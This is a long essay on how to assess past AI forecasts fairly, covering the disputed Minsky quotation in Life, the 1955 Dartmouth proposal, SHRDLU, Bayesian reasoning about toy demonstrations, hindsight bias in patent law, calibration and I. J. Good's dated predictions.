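Some of the errors can be checked without relying on anyone's memory. Darrach spelled the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and called the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that, with the right devices and instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months and decide for itself to lay bridges over crevices. Crevier says the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor. The wrong names show only carelessness, but the passage about the moon shows Darrach was willing to exaggerate what the machines could do.

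The rest of the article is also hard to reconcile with the quotation. Darrach reported that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English, and that computers were "still in nursery school" at ordinary language. That autumn, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had started a two-year project to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that Mary did not have her little lamb for lunch. It would be odd, though not impossible, for Minsky to be working on that problem and still expect a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978.

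Minsky's other statements point to a much later date. In 1961 he had given a timeframe of a lifetime. Burck reported in 1964 that Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people "in many ways" in thirty years, or about 1994, and Minsky's 1967 forecast implies a similar date. He could have become far more optimistic by 1970, but Muehlhauser cites no other statement from the period that would show it.

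### What forecasters remember

In the 1997 interview, Minsky also described his 1970 views as "realism". He recalled a range of four to four hundred years, which came from a remark by John McCarthy and was conditional on researchers working really hard. The earliest similar remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find is from 1977 and gives a range of five to 500 years.

One part of the recollection has support from the time, since Minsky stated the same condition about hard work in Fortune in 1964. The enormous range has no such support, and it is what hindsight bias would lead us to expect. By 1997 everyone knew that human-level AI had not arrived in the 1970s, and a range that wide would have fitted almost any outcome.

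The evidence about McCarthy himself is just as unsatisfactory. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. That goal is hard to reconcile with the five to 500 years McCarthy gave in 1977. But Moravec was writing twenty-five years after the event, and McCarthy's 1977 remark doesn't show what he thought in 1963.

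Simon remembered his predictions as more accurate than they were. Langlois cites a 1994 interview in which Simon said that all of them had come true except that a computer would become chess champion, and that this one was only late. Taken literally, "all" includes his claim that machines would soon be able to perform every human function in an organisation.

Because of such cases, *AI prediction case study 1* recommends judging only the prediction as written at the time and ignoring the author's later justifications and clarifications. This works well for Simon's sentence, which he wrote himself, but it needs adjusting for the Life quotation, because Darrach wrote that text. Minsky's denial is legitimate evidence about whether he said those words, though his recollection of being a realist is much weaker evidence of what he believed.

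Life certainly printed the quotation, and Minsky almost certainly denied it promptly. The quotation is probably inaccurate, given Darrach's exaggerations, Raphael's testimony and the much longer timescales in Minsky's earlier statements. Minsky may have made a remark hedged with conditions, like the one in Fortune, and Darrach may have dropped the hedges, but this is a guess. The quotation is too doubtful to use in judging how well Minsky reasoned.

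Minsky had called himself "convinced" in his own book three years before the Life article, so concluding that he was cautious because the magazine misquoted him would repeat the charitable mistake.

### A completed record

This is how the record looks for the Life quotation:

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Marvin Minsky, according to the journalist Brad Darrach, who is the only source for the words |
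| Date | Life, 20 November 1970. Darrach wrote only that the conversation was recent |
| Audience | Readers of a popular magazine. Darrach did not print the question he had asked |
| Exact claim | A machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" |
| Type | Timeline |
| Deadline | "From three to eight years", which means 1973 to 1978 |
| Conditions | None printed |
| Stated confidence | No figure. Minsky's supposed words are "we will have". "Quiet certitude" is Darrach's description |
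| Disputes | Minsky denied the quotation at the time and again in an interview published in 1997. Raphael said that Darrach invented other quotations and a demonstration. Probably inaccurate |
| Other statements | 1961: machines "may" surpass people within a lifetime. 1964: smarter "in many ways" in thirty years (Burck). 1967: "convinced", within a generation |

The 1967 forecast should be recorded separately, and Minsky should be judged by that record because he wrote and published the words himself.

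## Rebuild the evidence available at the time

Once the assessor knows what a forecaster wrote and when, she can work out what evidence he had. She does this with a dated evidence list, which records when each item became available. It should cover:

- *Published results*, dated by when readers could get them.
- *Results in private circulation*, such as drafts, letters and talks.
- *Known failures*. Researchers seldom publish these on their own, so they tend to turn up in passing remarks in grant proposals and progress reports.
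- *Hardware*: the speed and memory of the computers people had, and of those they had good reason to expect.
- *Theory*, including conjectures that shaped people's expectations before anyone had built anything.
- *Unasked questions*: questions that seem important now, with the date when somebody first raised them.

Publication dates alone can mislead because some researchers saw work before it was published. The book *Automata Studies* came out in 1956, but its editors, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, had seen many of the papers by the summer of 1955. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled finding them pedestrian. According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Ray Solomonoff, who worked on machines that learn to predict, circulated a manuscript at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and presented a paper with the same title in 1957. Someone who attended the workshop could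 have used his ideas that autumn, while most other researchers would have had to wait for the paper.

Beside each item, the assessor notes whether the forecaster knew it, could have found it with ordinary effort, or could not have known it because nobody did. Letters, footnotes and job titles help to show what a person knew. The assessor can criticize a forecaster seriously for ignoring evidence he had, more mildly for missing something a colleague could have told him, and not at all for missing what nobody knew. Items nobody knew at the time still belong on the list, with their dates, because an assessor who has written down that an idea dates from the 1980s is less likely to use it by accident against someone writing in 1955.

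Ordinary effort means effort by the standards of the time. A search engine can now find an obscure conference paper from 1954 in seconds, but a researcher in 1955 had to know it existed and then get a copy. It helps to check whether others in the same position found it.

### Historians on anachronism

Historians have argued for almost a century about how to avoid reading the present into the past. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) criticised colleagues who praised revolutions "provided they have been successful" and told a story that ratified the present. He warned that a historian who goes "to hunt for the present in the past" will misunderstand the past. His example was Magna Carta, which readers had taken for something like a modern document until research put it back in its feudal setting.

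Judgments of past AI researchers depend on the state of the field when their history is written. In 1990, when the field had a poor reputation, the optimists of the 1950s looked foolish. Now that neural networks dominate, a writer can describe the same people as right to be hopeful but wrong to rely on hand-written rules, even though the evidence they had has not changed.

Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, objected to crediting authors with ideas they could not have had. Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer, made some Aristotelian remarks about the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars debated whether he had a doctrine of the separation of powers. Skinner called the debate "wholly meaningless", because the doctrine grew out of an interpretation of Roman history first put forward about two centuries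 after Marsilius died.

The same rule applies to blame. "Failing presupposes trying", Skinner wrote, so we cannot say that someone failed to do something he could not have intended. In 1955 Marvin Minsky described a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. He was extending his doctoral work on nerve nets, so the assessor should judge the idea against what people knew about nerve nets then, rather than credit him with anticipating today's AI systems or blame him for not seeing what they would require.

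The philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Idea of History* that a historian reading a Roman emperor's edict must picture the situation as the emperor saw it, work out the possible ways of dealing with it, and see the reasons for choosing one of them. Applied to AI, this means asking what else a researcher could have done. In 1955, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM saw two ways to make a machine show originality: find out how the brain does it and copy that, or pick a class of problems and try to write programs that solve them. He had put most of his effort into studying the brain because he already understood computers well and wanted to master the rest of the relevant science. That was a sensible reason at the time, regardless of the results.

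Collingwood also held that the historian revives the very act of thought that the past person performed. Robson (2024) notes in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History* that philosophers who have not ignored this claim have almost all rejected it. An assessor does not need the claim, because she only has to reconstruct Rochester's problem and his options.

### Why some present knowledge is necessary

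If followed strictly, these rules would prevent anyone from noticing what a past researcher overlooked, because they limit us to the questions people asked at the time. Butterfield broke his own rule. Jardine (2003), in *Whigs and Stories*, recalls that Butterfield, in his later history of science, declared that the Scientific Revolution outshone everything since the rise of Christianity, a judgement he could make only in hindsight. Skinner himself conceded that nobody can read an old text without bringing some expectations to it.

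Skinner went on to argue that philosophy has no lasting problems, only individual answers to individual questions. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, replies that Skinner's arguments do not support his position and share the flaws he found in other people's methods. Whether or not Skinner is right about philosophy, some questions in AI have lasted. Researchers today would immediately understand the 1955 heading "How Can a Computer be Programmed to Use a Language", though they would answer it differently.

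Chess shows how present knowledge can help rebuild the evidence available at the time. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human thought. Some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, which counts against this belief, but Feigenbaum and McCorduck think there is "no use" in saying now that somebody should have noticed.

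They are too lenient. Anyone who had spent a few evenings at a chess club could have met such players, so the list should include this fact as something a researcher could have found. But we can easily exaggerate how obvious its significance was. After reading the old forecasts and criticisms, Muehlhauser was unsure whether he would have asked the right sceptical questions at the time. A modern reader may use everything she knows to choose her questions, as long as she answers them only with evidence from before the forecast.

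### What the Dartmouth proposal promised

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people together for two months. They were applying for money, so they had a reason to sound hopeful. They were also as well qualified as anyone alive:

- John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth College, had worked on the theory of computation.
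- Marvin Minsky, then a junior fellow at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets.
- Nathaniel Rochester managed information research at IBM and was one of the two engineers responsible for the design of the IBM 701, a large computer in wide use.
- Claude Shannon, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had founded information theory, the mathematical study of communication.

In the first paragraph, the authors conjecture that a machine can "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence. They then say they will try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems so far reserved for humans, and improve themselves. The paragraph ends with its only forecast, which is that if well-chosen scientists work together for a summer, "a significant advance can be made" on at least one of the four.

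The forecast therefore required only progress on one of the four problems, not a solution to any of them, and it depended on the group working together. "Significant" is vague, but nobody would normally use "a significant advance" on a problem to mean solving it.

The rest of the proposal is cautious, but readers can easily miss this because the version AI Magazine printed in 2006 omits the individual research plans, where McCarthy and colleagues expressed many of their doubts. Minsky called one of his ideas "very tentative". Rochester thought either of his two approaches would probably succeed eventually, but that it was not clear "how many years or generations it would take".

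### What its authors knew in August 1955

By then, computers had taken over long calculations that previously only highly trained people could do. Mathematicians also used them to estimate answers to problems too complicated to solve directly, by running thousands of random trials. Rochester's field included simulating networks of neurons. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory (about nine kilobytes), according to *AI prediction case study 1*.

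AI itself had produced much less. McCarthy recalled that when the workshop met a year later, only two groups had results from computer programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play checkers, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic. McCarthy said that he and Minsky "had theories".

The Dartmouth proposal openly described what had not worked. Rochester reported that simulated neuron nets had "not yielded a way to solve problems requiring originality", and that a first set of experiments had forced a revision of the theory. Minsky wrote that a machine that learned by trial and error would progress only by "painfully slow steps" unless it could form abstractions from what it sensed. McCarthy listed several useful properties of English that no formal language yet had. All four proposers also knew that trying every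 possible answer in order was an inefficient way to solve a problem.

It is harder to establish what they knew of Newell and Simon, who had begun continuous work on AI in 1954. McCarthy could not remember in 1987 whether he had heard of them when he planned the workshop. In June 1955 he and Shannon discussed possible participants with an official of the Rockefeller Foundation. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* gives names from that meeting, but Newell and Simon are not among them, and the proposal does not mention them either. This is weak evidence that McCarthy had not yet heard of them, since he may have had other reasons for leaving them out.

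One online copy of McCarthy and colleagues ends with a list of people interested in AI, which someone must have compiled after the summer of 1956 because it includes people who "visited" the workshop. Both men appear on the list, which could be mistaken for proof of the opposite. The same appended page contains a well-known definition of the AI problem, as getting a machine to act in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Grace Solomonoff quotes this definition as part of the 1955 proposal, but says in a footnote that it was missing from Ray Solomonoff's copy. An assessor who dates the whole file to August 1955 will credit McCarthy and his colleagues with contacts, and perhaps a definition, that they acquired later.

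McCarthy's memory cannot settle such points. He believed that Oliver Selfridge was also an author of the proposal and that its budget was $15,000, but Selfridge is not among the four authors and the budget was $13,500. He also remembered thinking that a summer's work "might" bring significant progress, which is more cautious than the "can" in the 1955 proposal.

A shortened evidence list for the proposal might look like this:

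| Item | Available from | Position on 31 August 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing's paper on machine intelligence | 1950 | The authors could have found it, if they did not know it |
| Minsky's thesis on learning in nerve nets | 1954 | Minsky wrote it |
| Memory of the IBM 701 | In wide use by 1955 | Rochester helped to design the machine |
| Failure of simulated neuron nets to produce originality | By August 1955 | Rochester reported it in the proposal |
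| Papers for *Automata Studies* | Drafts in 1955, book in 1956 | Shannon and McCarthy had seen many of them |
| Newell and Simon's early work | Under way from 1954 | Uncertain. The authors could perhaps have found it by asking around |
| Existence of brilliant but otherwise unexceptional chess players | Long before 1955 | Easy to find, but AI researchers seem not to have asked what it implied |
| Results from the Logic Theorist | 1956 | Nobody had them |
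| Moravec's paradox | 1980s | Nobody had stated it |
| Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power | 1997 | Nobody had it |

### Hard for people, hard for machines

Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, is the principle that high-level reasoning takes very little computation, while perception and movement take an enormous amount. It fits Mitchell's point that people underestimate how hard it is for machines to see and walk. Both are easy to hold against the people of 1955 in hindsight.

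*AI prediction case study 1* points out that nobody had recognised the paradox by 1955, so it was natural to assume that tasks hard for people would also be hard for machines, and likewise for easy ones. Computers were already doing mathematics that only very able people could do, while any child can hold a conversation. According to Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors, there was no reason at the time to suspect that parsing English was much harder than what computers could already do.

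Shannon's research plan fits this account. He noted that discussions of machine intelligence often focused on the most advanced human activities, such as proving theorems, writing music or playing chess. He proposed starting with brain models in very simple environments and working up to such activities "through a series of easy stages". He treated the tasks people find most advanced as the last ones a machine would master.

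The assumption was reasonable, but a careful person could have doubted it in 1955. McCarthy's list of what formal languages lacked was a reason to expect trouble with English, though it didn't show how much. Computers could also already do long calculations that exhausted people, so a task's difficulty for humans was an unreliable guide to its difficulty for machines. That was half of Moravec's paradox. The other half, that machines would struggle with what people find effortless, was much harder to anticipate before researchers had seriously tried to build machines that could see and move. Nobody yet had the evidence to replace the assumption with Moravec's.

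### A later estimate of the brain

A single number from a later period can distort how we judge an earlier prediction. In a comment below *AI prediction case study 1*, a reader cites Moravec's 1997 estimate that simulating human behaviour would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Computers of the mid-1950s managed thousands or tens of thousands, which is too few by a factor of billions. This comparison makes the hopes of 1955 look absurd, but it relies on an estimate made 42 years later.

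But Moravec had four more decades of neuroscience to draw on, as well as long experience of how much computation robots need to see. He was also writing after AI had disappointed people, and a large estimate of the brain's computing power helped explain why. His figure did not exist in 1955, so the assessor must leave it out when she judges the proposal.

She can still compare the computers of 1955 with what intelligence seemed to require, because there was evidence on this at the time. In 1950 Turing guessed that a computer would need about a billion bits of memory to pass for a person in a short conversation, and that this would happen in about fifty years. That is roughly 13,600 times the memory of the 701, so by his estimate the computers of 1955 had far too little memory for such a conversation.

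McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the speed and memory of existing computers "may be insufficient" to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They blamed people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines they had. Turing had also thought the problem was mainly one of programming, but he was counting on engineers to supply much more memory. The statement by McCarthy and colleagues is defensible as a claim about what held up research in 1955, since nobody knew how to write the programs. If they meant that the right program would have made existing machines intelligent, Turing's guess that much more memory was needed was a reason for doubt, though it was only a guess.

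In a related criticism, Armstrong and his co-authors argue that, because computers like the 701 were so much simpler than the brain, anyone who assumed that AI was possible was also assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. They call this assumption neither obviously wrong nor obviously right. But someone who expected AI to run on later, more complex computers could think it possible without believing that the brain wasted any processing.

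### Was the plan overconfident?

Armstrong and his co-authors find the plan plausible by the standards of 1955. They think it would have seemed ideal if its authors had shown more humility and noted which parts might turn out to be hard. This criticism is fair because it relies on what people could have known at the time. Philosophers had long pointed out how complex and subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have come from the easiest problems.

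The complaint about qualifiers is only partly right, and it fits poorly with the same essay's remark that the full proposal does not seem excessively optimistic. The Dartmouth proposal called its central idea a conjecture, said that one approach to language had never been "very precisely formulated", and described the existing results on neuron nets as partial. Rochester did not commit himself to a particular generation.

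*AI prediction case study 1* calls the proposal's predictions "very wrong" because all the tasks proved much harder than its authors claimed and nobody had completed them by the time of the essay, around 2013. This treats a list of problems to work on as a list of problems the proposal's authors expected to solve. They did not say how hard the tasks were, and they predicted an advance on at least one. Computers can now use language fluently, so the outcome looks quite different from how it looked in 2013, but this doesn't change how reasonable the proposal was, because the evidence its authors had when they wrote it is the same.

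Whether the actual forecast came true is debatable, partly because its condition was not met. The foundation gave about half the money requested, and Grace Solomonoff found that only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the full eight weeks. McCarthy remembered "no real joint work". Still, Minsky's suggestion that a program could use diagrams to guide geometry proofs led to a working theorem prover at IBM by 1959, and Ray Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on induction that summer. Some people would call this work a significant advance, though McCarthy called the direct scientific result "meager".

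The timescale was the part of the forecast most open to criticism. The proposal gives no reason to think that a summer would be long enough. McCarthy later recalled that he had heard of one successful summer study, which the RAND Corporation ran on a defence topic. But according to the proposal, Rochester had been working on originality, on and off, for about five years and still could not say what stage he would have reached by the following summer. A reader at the Rockefeller Foundation could have asked in 1955 why ten people should expect to do much better in two months.

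## Judge the step from the evidence to the forecast

A dated evidence list shows what a forecaster could have known, but two people with the same list can draw different conclusions from it. The assessor next decides how far the evidence supported the forecast. In early AI, the evidence was often a program that did something impressive in a toy domain, and the forecast assumed that similar methods would work outside it. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, is a good case because it was one of the most impressive of these programs and Winograd explained in detail how it worked.

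### How SHRDLU worked

SHRDLU held typed conversations in English about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table shown on a screen. It could move these objects with a simulated robot hand. It did not need vision because it started with a complete list of the objects' sizes, shapes, colours and positions, as Winograd (1971) explained in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*. It knew about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to process a sentence.

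SHRDLU parsed a sentence (worked out its grammatical structure), found its meaning and reasoned about it together. Winograd did not think a program could understand a sentence by doing these one after another. One of his examples is the instruction "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", which could mean putting a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or putting the pyramid on a block that is already in the box. Whenever the parser completed a phrase, it called other parts of the program to check whether the phrase made sense and fitted the scene. In this scene the block was in the box, so SHRDLU put the pyramid on it without asking what the person meant.

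It planned by breaking each goal into smaller ones. Much of its knowledge took the form of short procedures in PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed. When told to pick up a big red block with a green one on top, it first had to clear the red block by finding an empty space and moving the green block there.

SHRDLU kept a record of these goals, so it could answer questions about its own actions. In the conversation Winograd printed, someone asks why it picked up a green pyramid, and it replies, "To get rid of it." The person keeps asking why, and each answer comes from one goal higher in the record. It got rid of the pyramid to clear a red cube, cleared the cube to put it on a large green one, and did that to build a stack. Asked why it built the stack, it gives its fifth answer, "Because you asked me to."

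It also kept track of what the conversation was about. When told to grasp "the pyramid" while there were three in the scene, it replied that it didn't understand which one the person meant. Two instructions later, it reported that the box contained a blue pyramid, and it took "the pyramid" in the next question to mean that one. After the person taught it the word "steeple", for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it built one.

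### What SHRDLU seemed to show

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *AI prediction case study 1*, has defended the researchers who took SHRDLU as a sign that symbolic AI was close to succeeding. An outsider might have thought that something very complicated produced SHRDLU's fluent answers. The experts knew how simple the program was, so they could conclude that if it could understand English, understanding was not very complicated.

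Armstrong adds that the main reason we deny that SHRDLU truly understood anything is that its methods later failed elsewhere. If symbolic AI had later passed the Turing test, we would probably call SHRDLU an early example of a machine with understanding. He concludes that the researchers' belief was reasonable but held too confidently. He doesn't quote anyone who reasoned this way, so he is best read as defending an argument available in 1971 rather than a particular forecast.

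One objection is that Winograd's colleagues should perhaps have been less impressed by SHRDLU from the start, since Winograd, who knew it best, soon came to doubt its methods. After moving to Stanford in 1973, he began a series of books on language but published only the first, on syntax. He later said that successful communication depends on real intelligence in the listener. In the 1980s, after reading the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI, he co-wrote a book that rejected much of the thinking behind his early work.

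But these doubts came after 1971, so we can't use them to judge what a researcher should have concluded that year. Winograd's thesis is better evidence, and it supports both sides. He wrote that his language programs "do not depend on any special subject matter" and that others had already adapted them to different uses. His grammar seemed flexible enough to handle as much of the complexity of English as he wanted.

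But he also called the work "a small step" and admitted that the program covered only a tiny, simplified subject. He thought that widening its knowledge would take much more than a bigger memory, and that even children's stories involved "tremendous complexities". He warned that the ease of teaching it a word like "steeple" was a little deceptive, because it already had all the concepts in the definition. The "face" of a block would require a new concept, of something that is part of an object but not an object itself, and adding that concept might mean changing the program's whole model of the world.

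A researcher who read the whole thesis in 1971 would therefore have known that Winograd regarded extending the program as an unsolved problem. But he suggested that languages like PLANNER might be a beginning.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes it clearer where the argument is strong and where it is weak. Let H be the hypothesis "these methods extend to ordinary language", and let D be the demonstration, a program that converses as well as SHRDLU did about a toy domain. Then:

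P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / [P(D | H) · P(H) + P(D | not H) · P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability a researcher gave H before seeing the demonstration, and P(H | D) is the posterior, the probability she should give it afterwards. P(D | H) is the probability of such a demonstration if the methods do extend, and P(D | not H) is the probability if they don't. The likelihood ratio, P(D | H) divided by P(D | not H), measures how strongly the demonstration supports H.

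The figures below are only illustrative. They assume a prior of 0.3 and a 0.8 chance of the demonstration if H is true.

| Chance of the demonstration if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 |

A researcher who started out doubtful should have become fairly confident that the methods would extend if such a success was very unlikely otherwise. If the success was fairly likely even with methods that didn't extend, she should still have thought that they probably wouldn't. To be 90 per cent sure that they would, she would have needed to put the chance of seeing the success with methods that didn't extend below about 4 per cent. In his argument, Armstrong explains why we would expect to see SHRDLU if understanding is simple, but he says little about how likely SHRDLU was if understanding is complicated.

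The prior matters too. A researcher who started with a prior of 0.6 would have reached 0.75 even if a misleading success had a probability of 0.4. The assessor therefore has to check separately whether the evidence before SHRDLU justified a prior that high.

Applying this rule to people in 1971 isn't anachronistic, because they could reason in roughly this way without doing the sum. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a rational person should consider both prior probabilities and the weight of the evidence in every practical inference. He thought people nearly always did so to some extent, though he conceded that most statisticians still disagreed with him.

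H also doesn't imply a timeline. Even a researcher who was sure the methods would extend would have needed a further reason to expect it to take ten years rather than fifty.

### Machine translation and other warnings

The verdict depends on whether a researcher in 1971 had reason to expect that a program could succeed in a toy domain and fail outside it. She had such a reason in the history of machine translation. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within five years, or perhaps three. The American government funded a great deal of research until its advisers reported in 1966 that the work had failed.

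Winograd discussed this failure at the start of his thesis. He wrote that every project had run into "the same brick wall": the computer did not know what it was talking about. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a demonstration permit, either because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". French has masculine and feminine forms of "they", so a program translating either sentence must know which group is more likely to fear violence and which to want a revolution.

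A hopeful reader could therefore answer that the failure of machine translation was no guide to SHRDLU's prospects, because the translation programs had failed for lack of knowledge about their subject, and SHRDLU had knowledge of its own. This serious argument is the best reason for putting the chance of a misleading success well below 0.4.

However, Winograd could give SHRDLU all the knowledge it needed only because its world was so small. He had designed the blocks world more to give the program something to talk about than to simulate a robot realistically. SHRDLU would have worked just as well on its table of blocks even if symbolic methods were going to fail because nobody could write down and organise everything people know about councilmen, revolutions and the rest of ordinary life. Its success was therefore weak evidence against the methods failing for that reason.

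The problem was already familiar in 1960, when the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that a translation program would need something like a universal encyclopedia. His example was "the box was in the pen", in which a reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because a box would not fit inside a writing pen. Winograd mentioned this example as the kind of ambiguity that his approach could resolve, which was true if someone had given the program the relevant facts.

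Researchers also had reason to distrust impressive conversations. Winograd described ELIZA, a well-known program that imitated a psychiatrist by rearranging the user's words into questions and responding to a few key words with fixed phrases. SHRDLU was far better, because it could act on what people typed and check its answers against the scene. But ELIZA had shown that a program could seem to follow a conversation without understanding any of it.

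In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good reported a private warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on systems such as artificial neural nets "may be very misleading" when the systems have too few components. Fairthorne compared this to the scale effect in mechanical engineering, where a small model can behave differently from the full-sized machine. A reader could easily have applied the point to programs like SHRDLU, although Fairthorne was not talking about them.

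Some of the most quotable evidence appeared too late to be used in judging the forecasts. Muehlhauser cites Danny Hillis's recollection of visiting MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and finding it in a state of "explosive growth". Hillis joined as a graduate student a few years later, and only then found that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". If people at the laboratory where Winograd had worked were still learning this in the late 1970s, an assessor should not treat it as common knowledge in 1971.

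Even without that evidence, it is hard to defend putting the chance of a misleading success as low as 0.05. One prominent demonstration had already misled people about language, and there was a good explanation of how SHRDLU might do the same. A figure of 0.4 would have been reasonable in 1971, though nobody could have shown that it was right. SHRDLU was a good reason to be more hopeful about symbolic methods, as Armstrong says, but not to be confident that they would extend to ordinary language.

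### The skilled person in patent law

Someone who knows that symbolic AI stalled may find these warnings more obvious than they were. Patent courts face a similar difficulty. In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field on the date the inventor applied (or, under older law, made the invention). Judges and jurors have to decide this years later, when they know about the invention and may have used it.

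The test is a useful model for judging forecasters because it sets a fixed date and a fixed level of competence. The standard is what a competent person would have seen, so nobody has to match the best mind of the time. But the test assumes too much knowledge for this purpose. *Conjecture and Speculation in Patent Obviousness*, a legal commentary, criticizes it for giving this imaginary person only ordinary skill but "super-human knowledge" of all the technical information then in existence. A real AI researcher in 1971 could easily have missed one of the notes to Good's 1962 essay.

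The test does not protect people from hindsight bias. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) reports an experiment on such judgements in which people who knew about an invention were much more likely to think it had been obvious. The bias was stronger than in other kinds of legal decision, and jury instructions that explained it and warned against it did not help. Expertise also seems to offer little protection. According to 271 Patent Blog's summary of the research (2006), judges were as prone to the bias as jurors, and patent examiners were only slightly less so, by 0.2 standard deviations.

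Mandel also found that the bias persisted when people received what lawyers call secondary considerations, such as whether an invention met a long-standing need or whether others had tried and failed to make it. This suggests that more historical evidence may not be enough to correct a biased judgement. A dated evidence list is more thorough than a few such facts, but these results are a reason to combine it with other precautions, especially an assessor who doesn't know the outcome.

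The court that hears American patent appeals once applied a stricter rule, under which judges needed evidence of some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine known parts before they could call the combination obvious. In 2007, the Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of this rule in *KSR v. Teleflex*. *Cycles of Obviousness* (Holte and Sichelman, 2019) compared decisions before and after the case and found that courts judged inventions obvious substantially more often after it.

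This could mean that relaxing the rule let hindsight bias back in, or that the old rule had protected inventions that really were obvious. We can't tell which from the court decisions, because nobody has an independent record of which inventions were obvious at the time. The old rule did not appear to solve the problem when Mandel tested it in his experiment, which gives some reason to doubt that it was keeping hindsight bias out.

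Even so, the rule is useful to historians. Before blaming a forecaster for missing something, the assessor should check whether any document from the time pointed it out. For SHRDLU there are several, including the thesis itself, Bar-Hillel's paper and the 1966 report on translation. If she finds none, the point may seem obvious only because she knows what happened next.

### What a missed forecast is evidence of

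So far the outcome has played no part in judging the inference, but a missed forecast is still some evidence about the forecaster's calibration.

Suppose two forecasters each say that something is 70 per cent likely. One is well calibrated, so her 70 per cent claims fail 30 per cent of the time. The other is overconfident, and his fail 70 per cent of the time. A miss is therefore about 2.3 times as likely from him. If we first thought that either was equally likely to have made a forecast, a miss should make us 70 per cent sure that it was his, which leaves a 30 per cent chance that the forecaster was well calibrated.

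Four independent misses are much stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio is then (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, and the probability that the forecaster is overconfident rises from 50 to 97 per cent. But forecasts about early AI were seldom independent. If four of them depended on the assumption that hand-written rules would extend to ordinary language, they could all fail because that assumption was false. The four misses would then be no stronger evidence than one, and the likelihood ratio would be 7/3 again.

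Even partial dependence greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose the four forecasts are equally likely to be independent or to all come true or miss together. The probability of four misses is then about 0.47 for the overconfident forecaster and 0.15 for the calibrated one, a ratio of only about 3 to 1. The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the four forecasts because they had failed.

A miss counts more against a forecaster who was more certain. Events that a calibrated forecaster calls 95 per cent likely fail to happen 5 per cent of the time, so a miss is ten times as likely from someone whose 95 per cent claims come true only half the time. The stated confidence of an old forecast is therefore as important to record as its deadline.

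With a long list of forecasts, an assessor can measure calibration more directly by counting how many came true. Open Philanthropy finds it plausible that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's technology forecasts did perform poorly, but hard to imagine that the two men expected 90 to 95 per cent of such radical and specific predictions to come true. If they expected fewer, they were less overconfident than those percentages imply.

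We still need to examine the reasoning. A forecast's failure is useful evidence about how well the forecaster thinks when it is all we know, but the outcome adds much less when we can also judge the argument and the evidence behind it directly.

### How Good stated and revised his forecasts

Good is a useful example because he published several forecasts and usually said how uncertain he was. His earliest is in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). The 1970 date in the table comes from Muehlhauser. Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.

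| Year | What Good expected | When | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1979 | Twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives 1972 to 1989, if it happened within a century |
| 1962 | Machines that take on the hardest problems of science | 1978 | A guess that "may be wrong", with a cost of about $50 million to $5 billion |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By the end of the twentieth century | "More probable than not" |
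| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 | Plus or minus ten years |

The 1959 forecast is more cautious than it first appears. Good gave his range of 1972 to 1989 only on the condition that someone would build an artificial brain within a hundred years, which he called "odds on", meaning more likely than not. Suppose, for illustration, that "odds on" meant 60 per cent and that he expected the range to be right two times in three if the condition held. He would then have put the chance of an artificial brain in those years at only 40 per cent, so its failure to appear would not be surprising.

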